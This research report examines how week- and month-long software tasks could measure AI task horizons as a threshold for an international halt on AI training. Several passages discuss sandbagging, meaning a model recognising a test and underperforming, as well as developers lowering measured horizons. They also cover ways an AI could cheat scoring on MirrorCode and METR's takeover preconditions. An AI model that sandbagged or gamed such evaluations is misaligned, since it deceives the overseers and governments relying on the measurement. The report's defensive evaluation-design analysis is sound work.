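# Building and maintaining week- and month-long tasks to measure AI task horizons for an international halt agreement

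## What is a task horizon, and what would a halt agreement need from it?

An AI system's task horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured in the hours a skilled human would need to do it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. The measure built on a 2023 proposal by the researcher Richard Ngo to grade AI by how many hours an expert would need for the same work. METR's chart of rising horizons is now one of the best-known charts of AI progress.

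A measure in working hours also suits a treaty. Governments that wanted to avoid building dangerous AI could agree to halt the training of stronger systems once the horizon reaches a fixed length, the halt threshold. This report considers two lengths, a work week of 40 hours and a work month of about 167 hours. Somebody would have to build tasks that long, measure how long they take people, keep them secret, persuade rival governments that they are fair, and replace them as models master them.

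### From tasks to a number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's original method. It began with a task suite, meaning a set of tasks with scoring rules and human completion times. The suite had 170 tasks, most of them about software. Sixty-six take a person half a minute or less, such as picking out which of four files most likely holds a password. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. One of these asks for a script that converts data between formats, with the conversion rules to be inferred from examples, and takes a person 56 minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each allotted eight hours. A program scores every result.

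A task here means one coherent piece of work. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a manager could give them to a thousand people at once. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

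METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and most worked in the same computing environment as the AI. METR calls each timed attempt a baseline and the person a baseliner. The 2025 paper draws on more than 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, an average that one very slow person cannot raise much. For 21 tasks without a usable baseline, the researchers estimated the time.

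METR then connected each model to software that let it run commands, and had it attempt every task about eight times (six in later evaluations). Each run counted as a success or a failure. On tasks with graded scores, a run counted as a success if its score reached a threshold set at human performance.

The last step fits a curve to those results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the h and b that best fit the record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential becomes 1, and p is one half, so h is the 50% point.

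Suppose a suite has only four tasks, and a model attempts each of them nine times:

| Human time t | Successes in nine runs | Observed rate | Curve with h = 40 hours, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 8 | 0.89 | 40/45 = 0.89 |
| 20 hours | 6 | 0.67 | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| 80 hours | 3 | 0.33 | 40/120 = 0.33 |
| 320 hours | 1 | 0.11 | 40/360 = 0.11 |

With natural logarithms and b = 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), so the last column can be checked by hand. The horizon is 40 hours, or one work week, although the suite contains no 40-hour task. Real results scatter much more than these.

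The task horizons METR reported in 2025 ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in that trend than in any single model's horizon. If the suite's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's measured horizon will be too long and the doubling time will barely change. Forecasters can tolerate that error, but a halt threshold depends on the horizon's length, which is the less reliable of the two results.

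The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by allowing the added difficulty to vary with task length. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. The step from a week to a month may also be easier or harder than its ratio suggests, so the assumption needs to be checked there too.

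### What the number does not mean

A task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, expressed as the time they take a person. Many people mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write in one go what a person would write in several drafts. An inspector who logged how many hours a model had been running would therefore learn almost nothing about its horizon.

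A model with a 40-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every 40-hour job, and assuming otherwise is the other common error. Even within METR's suite, success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the 50% success rate partly reflects which tasks the model can do at all.

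The gap is wider outside the suite. METR's baseliners start a task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, while most paid work relies on that knowledge. On a handful of real repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models of the day failed in some 30 attempts at one repair that took a maintainer less than five minutes. The contractors' times predicted the models' results reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for 2026 using figures from inside two AI companies. At a stricter success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples show that a horizon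 of "one week" means little unless the type of work is specified. They do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because they compare an extrapolation with results on different tasks.

### Why a week, and why a month

The main reason to treat these lengths as danger levels is that AI systems might automate AI research. If they can do the work of AI researchers, each generation speeds up the building of the next, and governments may have little time to react. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research likely once horizons reached "tens of hours", a range that includes a 40-hour work week.

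METR has used the horizon this way when judging particular models. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named two developments that could precede an AI takeover: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and defend the resources to run itself outside human control. It projected that the horizons of OpenAI's models would stay under 20 hours for the next six months and judged that too low for either development. Part of the reasoning was that if checking an AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, researchers can't get a tenfold speed-up unless they largely stop checking, and agents at that level were too unreliable to leave unchecked. This judgement places the danger zone somewhere above 20 hours, at a point METR did not specify.

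Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons in their 2025 paper for choosing a one-month horizon. First, Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month for each task would exceed people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might pick up the background of a project as employees do. Kwa and colleagues added that they could not rule out catastrophic harm from a system at this level, even one that failed half the time. Ngo's claim covers all kinds of intellectual work, though, and they acknowledged that a month-long horizon on software tasks is a narrower achievement.

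AI agents have progressed faster than METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) projected. In March 2025, it put agents capable of many week-long tasks two to four years away. Twenty months later, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks of about a work week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Going from a work week (40 hours) to a work month (167 hours) takes just over two doublings, or about seven and a half months at that pace. An agreement with a one-week threshold would therefore take effect almost as soon as it was signed, while a one-month threshold might not be reached until the middle of 2027.

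Research seems to have sped up as horizons reached tens of hours. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the gain to AI. That is far below tenfold, and outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

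The main doubt is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to research, where much of the work is deciding what to try. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A week-long horizon on software tasks is decent evidence that AI is speeding up research, but poor evidence that it can run research alone. It is therefore more useful as an early warning than as a line between safe and unsafe AI.

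### Who has proposed a capability trigger

The idea of pausing AI work after a failed test is older than the task horizon. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain work, other developers should learn of the failure and pause related work, and all of them should resume only after putting precautions in place. The scheme would bind companies and test for specific dangers.

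In a January 2026 note for the research group Forethought, William MacAskill proposed that the United States commit in advance to a one-month pause at the start of an "intelligence explosion" and use the month for an international convention. A panel of experts would decide whether the explosion had started, using technical benchmarks, investment and economic data as guidelines. MacAskill gives no figure for any benchmark.

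Companies also set their own triggers. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. This trigger tracks AI's effect on the pace of progress, which the task horizon is supposed to predict. It also depends on data that only the company holds, which would make it awkward to use in an agreement between rival states.

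Draft treaties mostly base their limits on computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitors those above 10²². Scholefield and colleagues (2025) reviewed other proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found limits between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, along with one proposal that used qualitative levels of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. The campaign group PauseAI included capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's, but Scholefield and colleagues object that such a limit is hard to predict and enforce. The closest treaty language to a capability trigger is in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, which would let an international agency pause a training run that showed "worrisome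 AI capabilities or behaviors", but the draft attaches no number to "worrisome". None of these texts gives a figure for task horizon.

The preference for limiting computation is reasonable because inspectors can count chips and limit a training run before it starts. A horizon can be measured only once there is a model to test, and METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. But Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under a fixed cap. Horizon measurements would show that improvement, so inspectors could use a cap to slow progress and measure horizons to find out when the cap had become too loose.

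A September 2026 essay, *AI breakout time*, argues for setting any limit well below the dangerous level of capability. It draws on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. Because each AI system helps to build the next, progress is fastest just before the danger level, and a cheater who starts close to it may reach it before anyone notices. The essay recommends a margin of two to three years. On that reasoning, if the ability to do month-long tasks is itself dangerous, a one-month threshold is too late, and a one-week threshold may be too.

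### Five demands that a halt adds

METR built its task suite to inform researchers and the public. An agreement that could stop an industry based on one number would also need tasks at and above the threshold, human completion times that can be defended if challenged, secrecy about the tasks, credibility with a party that trusts no one, and continuity over years.

A suite needs tasks above the threshold because a horizon extrapolated from shorter tasks is unstable. Without the 80-hour and 320-hour tasks, the remaining two in the worked example still give a horizon of 40 hours, but now by extrapolation. One more lucky success on the 20-hour task, seven instead of six, would then raise the fitted horizon to about 163 hours, nearly a work month. With all four tasks in place, the same success raises it to only 47 hours. Real suites have had few tasks at the lengths that mattered most. *How to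 game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, the range that the best models' horizons were moving through in 2025. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1, the enlarged suite it introduced in January 2026.

Horizons are calculated directly from human times, so if every task really takes people twice as long as recorded, the horizon doubles too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A government told to stop training would challenge the human times first, asking who was timed and how much those people knew beforehand.

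Secrecy matters for any benchmark, because a model that has seen the answers in training will score too high. METR withholds most of its tasks for this reason. A halt threshold adds the opposite danger, because a developer about to be stopped wants a low score and could train a model to fail any tasks it knew. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy the letter of a treaty condition regardless of its purpose, and expects that others may try to keep restrictions in place after they are no longer needed. The tasks would have to stay hidden from both groups. Secrecy would not be enough if a model could recognise a test and underperform unprompted; METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists this as a possibility its researchers are preparing for.

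METR's current arrangements would not satisfy a rival state. For the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. This can work when a company and an evaluator are on good terms. Finke sets a stricter requirement for treaties, which is that all signatories must trust the evidence, even when the condition itself is clear. That makes it harder to keep a test secret, because the easiest way to convince doubters that a test is fair is to show it to them.

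Continuity is the requirement that ordinary benchmarking has met least well. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's suite from 170 tasks to 228, changed many models' horizon estimates, and slightly altered the trend. Within weeks METR reported that the new suite was nearly saturated, meaning that models solved so many of its hardest tasks that it could hardly set an upper bound on their ability. By November METR had added far longer tasks. Such revisions are tolerable in a chart, but MIRI wants a halt designed to last for decades if necessary, and "one work month" would have to keep the same meaning through many generations of tasks.

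## How long are the longest tasks in today's suites, and what can they measure?

Measuring a week-long horizon requires tasks of about a week and longer, and METR's suite had none for most of 2026. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

Most of its 228 tasks are far shorter. Sixty-six are half-minute tasks, 157 come from the HCAST collection and five from RE-Bench. By METR's count, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and very few of those reach 16 hours. People have completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, so the times for the other 26 are estimates.

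### Why a handful of tasks decide the result

Most tasks in a suite do little to locate a strong model's horizon. The model in the earlier worked example has a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 1, so the formula gives it a 99.96% chance of completing a one-minute task. That chance would hardly change if the horizon were 20 hours or 80, so a success gives almost no information about the horizon. On a 40-hour task, the chance of success changes quickly with the horizon. The information that one attempt gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, and is largest when p is one half.

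| Human time of the task | Predicted success, horizon 40 hours | Tasks needed to equal one 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.96% | 600 |
| 24 minutes | 99% | 26 |
| 4 hours | 91% | 3 |
| 40 hours | 50% | 1 |
| 400 hours | 9% | 3 |

The 66 half-minute tasks in TH1.1, more than a quarter of the suite, therefore together give less information about such a model than one task of the right length.

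Suppose a suite has five independent tasks of about 40 hours, and a model's true success rate across all possible tasks of that kind is 50%. By luck, the five in the suite may be unusually easy or hard for it. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the measured success rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of tasks. This is √(0.25/5), or about 22 percentage points, with five tasks, and √(0.25/50), or about 7 points, with 50.

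An error of 22 percentage points in the completion rate produces a very large error in the horizon. The formula gives a horizon of 105 hours if the model happens to complete 72% of the 40-hour tasks, and 15 hours if it happens to complete 28%.

| Tasks of about 40 hours | Standard error of the success rate | Horizon within one standard error | Horizon within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
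| 5 | 22 points | 15 to 105 hours | 2 to 717 hours |
| 20 | 11 points | 25 to 63 hours | 15 to 105 hours |
| 50 | 7 points | 30 to 53 hours | 22 to 72 hours |
| 100 | 5 points | 33 to 49 hours | 27 to 60 hours |

About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors, so the last column is the one to compare with METR's published intervals. With five tasks, a model whose true horizon is a week could appear to have a horizon of two hours or four months. With 50 tasks, the evaluator could at least tell a week-long horizon from a month-long one.

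Real curves are flatter than the one in this example. The figures METR published for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply a slope of about 0.6. Success then falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so the same error in the success rate produces a bigger error in hours. At that slope, even 50 tasks leave a range of 15 to 105 hours.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

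Running each task more times does little to make up for a shortage of week-long tasks, although it is much cheaper than writing new ones. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the model's inconsistency on a given task, which is a small part of the total. METR already runs each task six times or more.

METR found that GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near its horizon and always succeeded or always failed on the rest. If it completes the mixed tasks half the time, the standard error with five tasks and one run each is 22 points, as before. Six runs of each task reduce it to 19 points, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 18. Once an evaluator knows that a model always completes a task, running it again gives no information about how the model would do on tasks missing from the suite.

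Counting runs as if they were separate tasks makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Five tasks run six times each give 30 results, and treating all 30 as independent gives a standard error of 9 points, about half the real one. Fithian calls the assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong" and fits a model in which results on the same task tend to agree.

TH1.1's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of one to 20 similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Writing five week-long tasks and making ten variants of each would not produce 50 independent tasks.

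METR's published intervals take all of this into account. METR draws task families at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task. It calculates a horizon from the result and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these horizons. When a draw leaves out the few tasks that a model fails, few failures remain to lower the fitted curve for long tasks, and the horizon for that draw can be enormous. This is why the intervals of the strongest models extend much further upwards than downwards.

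### What happened when models reached the top

When METR introduced TH1.1, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which made its estimates much more precise. Claude Opus 4.5 was then the strongest model on METR's chart, and the confidence interval for its time horizon was 1.8 to 21 hours on the old suite and 2.8 to 12 hours on the new one. The top of the interval fell from 11.5 times the bottom to 4.3 times.

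The improvement in precision lasted for one generation of models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, so the horizon of Opus 4.6 was slightly less certain than that of Opus 4.5 had been before METR added tasks. The top is also more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

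| Anthropic model, measured on TH1.1 | Horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 1.0 to 2.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range | n/a |

Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, and the results on individual tasks explain why. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with human times above eight hours. According to the same essay, Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, but never completed the other five. Those five were the main reason its measured horizon was not higher, much as in the five-task example above.

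On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. That limit is about half the length of the suite's longest tasks. A model near the limit still fails some longer tasks, which bounds its horizon, but a model well above the limit fails hardly any.

METR added no models to the chart until November. At the doubling rate it later reported, horizons would have more than tripled in those six months. METR says that it publishes a horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind, but that its capacity is limited and its coverage incomplete. Its page listed recent models without a horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A voluntary evaluator can reasonably leave such a gap, but under a halt agreement with a one-week threshold, governments would have most needed a measurement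 in those months.

### How much a few tasks can move the number

*How to game the METR plot* criticized the original suite for having too few one- to four-hour tasks. METR enlarged the suite, but AI horizons also grew, and by early 2026 the same criticism applied to tasks of eight hours or more.

METR's own analysis from March 2026 contains the best evidence for the critics. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks, most models' results moved by 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at one RE-Bench problem, training a small chatbot, that Opus 4.5 had never completed. On three other RE-Bench problems, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

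METR's preferred explanation for the jump is that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation problems, where the aim is to make a program run faster or score higher, and that RE-Bench consists of such problems. The model could also have seen the public problems in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. If METR's explanation is right, the jump was a real gain in one kind of skill, and it raised the measured horizon by almost five hours because such problems made up a large share of the long tasks. A developer trying to stay below a halt threshold could exploit the same weakness to lower its model's measured horizon, by holding back one skill.

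Very easy tasks can distort the result too. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The calculated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model did at least as well on every task. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and a steep curve would give those failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly for long tasks, and with few long tasks to correct it, it crosses 50% too late. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner. A company could therefore lower its model's measured horizon by making the model more reliable at trivial tasks.

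One remedy is to give every model the same slope. In METR's tests, this version best predicted results on task families left out of the calculation, and Fithian found it more accurate than METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures. It also puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours, about 30% lower than the published figure. Separately, until March 2026, a mistaken setting in METR's program made all the curves slightly too shallow, and correcting it reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

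Errors in the human times probably bias horizons in the same direction. When researchers estimate the lengths of many tasks, the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be ones they overestimated. METR tried to correct for this by adding artificial errors to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to a dataset with no errors. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%. METR warns against relying on this correction, because the artificial errors sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. In a simpler check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. That reduced recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks cannot fully explain the long horizons.

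### METR's answer to the critics

METR accepts most of the criticism about precision, but replies that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty and that the published intervals already include it. The alternative calculations mostly lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but the results stayed inside those intervals. The intervals omit random error in the human times, but ErnestScribbler found that including it widens them by only 14%.

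The reply is a sound defence of the chart, because a 40% change won't mislead a reader who looks at the whole interval for Opus 4.6 rather than only the midpoint. But this defence relies on the interval being wide, and an interval from 5 to 66 hours is too wide for a halt threshold because it includes both a work day and a work week.

The intervals also describe only how the result would vary if METR drew a new set of tasks from the same population. METR acknowledges updating its pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria, and says the exercise showed the importance of defining which tasks the suite should represent. Without such a definition, two honest evaluators could each build a large suite, publish narrow intervals and still disagree by more than either interval allows.

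Cotra gives a different reason to take the long horizons seriously, which is that AI agents have done some projects that would take a person many weeks or months. Her examples are building a web browser, writing a C compiler and porting a large game to another system. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected. These projects are good evidence that the horizon of Opus 4.6 was not grossly overstated for precisely specified software. They cannot replace a measurement, because estimating a 50% horizon requires counting both successes and failures, and people write about the projects that went well while nobody has counted the ones that failed.

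### The November 2026 extension

The longer tasks that METR added in November make up TH2, the suite behind the update by Kinniment and colleagues, whose full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". The human times for these tasks are estimates, as Newsroom America reports, and some of the tasks are more open-ended than the original suite.

Faisal takes the update's two main figures, GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time, from reporting by The Information. They are consistent with the earlier results, since a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 40 hours in a little over six months. That is only weak confirmation, because the 12-hour starting point could have been 5 hours or 66.

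The result was near the top of what informed people had expected. In January 2026, before Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

A government can conclude more from a horizon of "about a work week" if many of the new tasks take close to 40 hours and they differ from one another. By the earlier arithmetic, an evaluator needs about 36 independent 40-hour tasks if the slope is 1, or about 95 if it is 0.6, to estimate a 40-hour horizon to within a factor of two either way with 95% confidence. Tasks of 20 or 80 hours can replace some of these, though each counts for somewhat less. By comparison, TH1.1 had 31 tasks in the whole range from 8 to 30 hours.

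Even that precision would leave a lot of room for argument, because a factor of two either way puts the true horizon anywhere between 20 and 80 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon takes just over seven months to grow from 20 to 80 hours. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has written sceptically about AI forecasts, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

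### A day, a week or a month

TH1.1 covers a threshold of one work day, or eight hours, reasonably well, since it has tasks both shorter and longer than that. But for the models that mattered, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, METR could not have certified with 95% confidence that either was above or below the threshold. The interval ran from 2.8 to 12 hours for Opus 4.5 and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

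An agreement would therefore have to state which part of the interval counts. If training must stop as soon as the upper end passes the threshold, Opus 4.6 would have triggered a one-week halt in February 2026, on a suite with no week-long tasks. If the estimate itself counts, GPT-6 Astra would trigger the halt in METR's November results. If the lower end must pass the threshold, a model whose estimate is as uncertain as that of Opus 4.6 would need an estimated horizon of about 90 hours to trigger a one-week halt. At the latest doubling time, moving from the lower end of the Opus 4.6 interval to the upper end would take about 13 months, so the choice of rule could shift the date of a halt by more than a year.

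For a one-week threshold, TH1.1 is useless and TH2 is the best instrument available. METR's 16-hour warning suggests a rough rule for how long a suite's tasks need to be. The longest tasks in TH1.1 took about 1.9 times as long as the longest horizon METR considered reliable. By the same ratio, measuring a 40-hour horizon requires tasks of up to about 75 hours, or nearly two work weeks. TH2 was built for horizons of this size, and METR has used it to measure one. Its results can support a statement that the best models are now at roughly a week, but they would be much harder to defend as proof that one company's model is at 45 hours and must stop while a competitor's is at 35 and may continue.

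Evaluators have hardly begun to write tasks long enough for a one-month threshold. By the same ratio, a suite would need tasks of about 310 hours, each nearly two months of full-time work for a skilled person. A suite whose longest tasks took 200 hours would extend only a quarter of a doubling beyond a work month, and by this rule its results would become unreliable at about 107 hours. A model with a one-month horizon would succeed more than half the time on nearly every task in it, as Claude Mythos Preview did on TH1.1. No model has yet reached a month on METR's chart, so nobody has seen how any suite performs at that horizon.

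## What makes a week- or month-long task hard to build and score?

To measure a one-month horizon, an evaluator needs projects that take a skilled person a month and still count as one task. Many large projects don't qualify because they are collections of small tasks, such as METR's example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. METR also excludes searching for a few facts in a ten-million-word text. At 250 words a minute, one reader would need about 667 hours, or four work months, but a hundred readers or a hundred copies of an AI could divide up the text and finish within a day.

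Most projects can be only partly divided among people. Suppose a program takes one engineer 167 hours, or about a work month, with 40 hours spent on a core that everything else relies on and 127 hours on 40 separate commands. Once the core exists, 40 engineers could each write one command in about three hours, so a team could finish the program in about 43 hours, or roughly a work week. METR requires only that people can't split a task "trivially", so one evaluator could fairly record this program as a 167-hour task, while another could count only the longest chain of dependent steps and record it as a 43-hour one. An agreement would need a stricter rule, such as a limit on how much faster a large team could finish than one person.

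### A month of work without colleagues

Some month-long projects are single, coherent tasks, but people rarely do them alone. They ask colleagues for help, get drafts sent back, and learn halfway through that the client wants something else. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes Kwa and colleagues' list of what their own tasks leave out. None of the tasks involves other people or AI agents, the surroundings rarely change unless the person or AI under test changes them, and few tasks have serious consequences for a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues avoided unforgiving tasks partly to hold down the cost of baselines. That motive is stronger for long tasks, because an error that ruins a month-long attempt in its last week wastes at least three weeks' pay.

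Witkin concludes that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin relies partly on Kwa and colleagues, who rated their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. No model they tested completed more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure doesn't show what current models can do, and the messier tasks may also have been longer. The objection to the task design is less likely to go out of date. Leaving out colleagues removes much of what makes a month-long project hard, though it changes little in a one-hour coding task.

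An evaluator could restore some of this by having a hired person or another AI play the client. But each baseliner and each model would ask different questions, and one unusually helpful answer could shorten the task by days. A scripted change is easier to keep the same for everyone. For instance, the evaluator could tell each participant that the client now needs a second file format once that participant finishes a particular part of the work. Sending the message on the tenth day would not work, because an AI may finish in hours. Builders of long tasks have mostly avoided the problem by choosing work that one person could do alone from a fixed description.

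### Building one task

A task starts with an idea whose answer the author can check. Finding one can be fairly easy for tasks of two or three days. One hobbyist who contributed a task of about 20 hours to METR designed it in less than 20 hours. Much of the effort went into converting the task to METR's format and recruiting and managing a tester. The hobbyist described the pay as a couple of thousand dollars per task, and doubted that the difficulty of writing tasks could be what limited METR's supply.

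A suite needs between 36 and 95 independent tasks near the threshold to estimate a horizon to within a factor of two, by the arithmetic in the previous section. At $2,000 each, 95 tasks would cost only $190,000. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* puts the cost of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, at about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. The same essay argues that each new benchmark will cost more as models improve.

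The hobbyist's experience probably does not extend to month-long tasks. The task was a kind of puzzle, and a puzzle's author knows the answer from the start. If an author had to finish a month-long engineering project to learn what a correct result looks like, every task would take a month to build. *MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, avoids this by using existing software. It consists of 25 programs that an AI must rebuild without seeing their source code. One of them, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands.

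The builder then needs a specification detailed enough for a competent stranger to finish the work without asking questions. For a new program of gotree's size, it would be long. Epoch AI instead supplies the program's documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that the AI can run but not read. If the documentation is unclear about a command, the AI can run the command and look at the output.

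The AI works in a computing environment without internet access, so it can't download the original code or other people's libraries. The environment also needs generous limits on time and computation, since a model that runs out of either will fail a task it could have done. Many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per attempt, but a single attempt at one of MirrorCode's largest programs cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. If every run cost that much, testing one model six times on each of 36 tasks would cost about $560,000, and on each of 95 tasks about $1.5 million.

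The next step is to write the scoring code. Epoch collects hundreds to thousands of tests for each program, including some from the original developers, some from real data and some that it generates with AI's help. The rebuilt program must match the original's output exactly on every test.

The builder also has to look for ways an AI could pass without doing the work. In MirrorCode, an AI could write a program that secretly calls the original, so Epoch scores the result in a separate environment where the original is missing. This also prevents the AI from tampering with the scoring. An AI could also store the expected outputs in a table, so Epoch hides 34% of the tests on average. Epoch then told an AI agent to cheat its way to a high score, and no attempt succeeded against the current version.

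The trial by a human tester is the stage that takes much more time as tasks get longer. One trial each of 36 month-long tasks would take about 6,000 hours, or three years of one person's work, and 95 tasks would take eight years. If a trial exposes a fault in the instructions, the task may also need a second tester, because the first now knows too much about the solution. These hours are in addition to those spent on baselines.

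Faults still turn up during evaluations. The 1,000 or so runs in a METR evaluation should take around a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need repairs, so METR has to restart runs. A 19-day run that has to be restarted takes almost three more weeks. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon of the best models grows by about 13% over those weeks.

### Rebuilding existing software

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 working hours). The result is good evidence that AI can do more than a week's worth of this kind of work, but much weaker evidence that it can do a month's worth.

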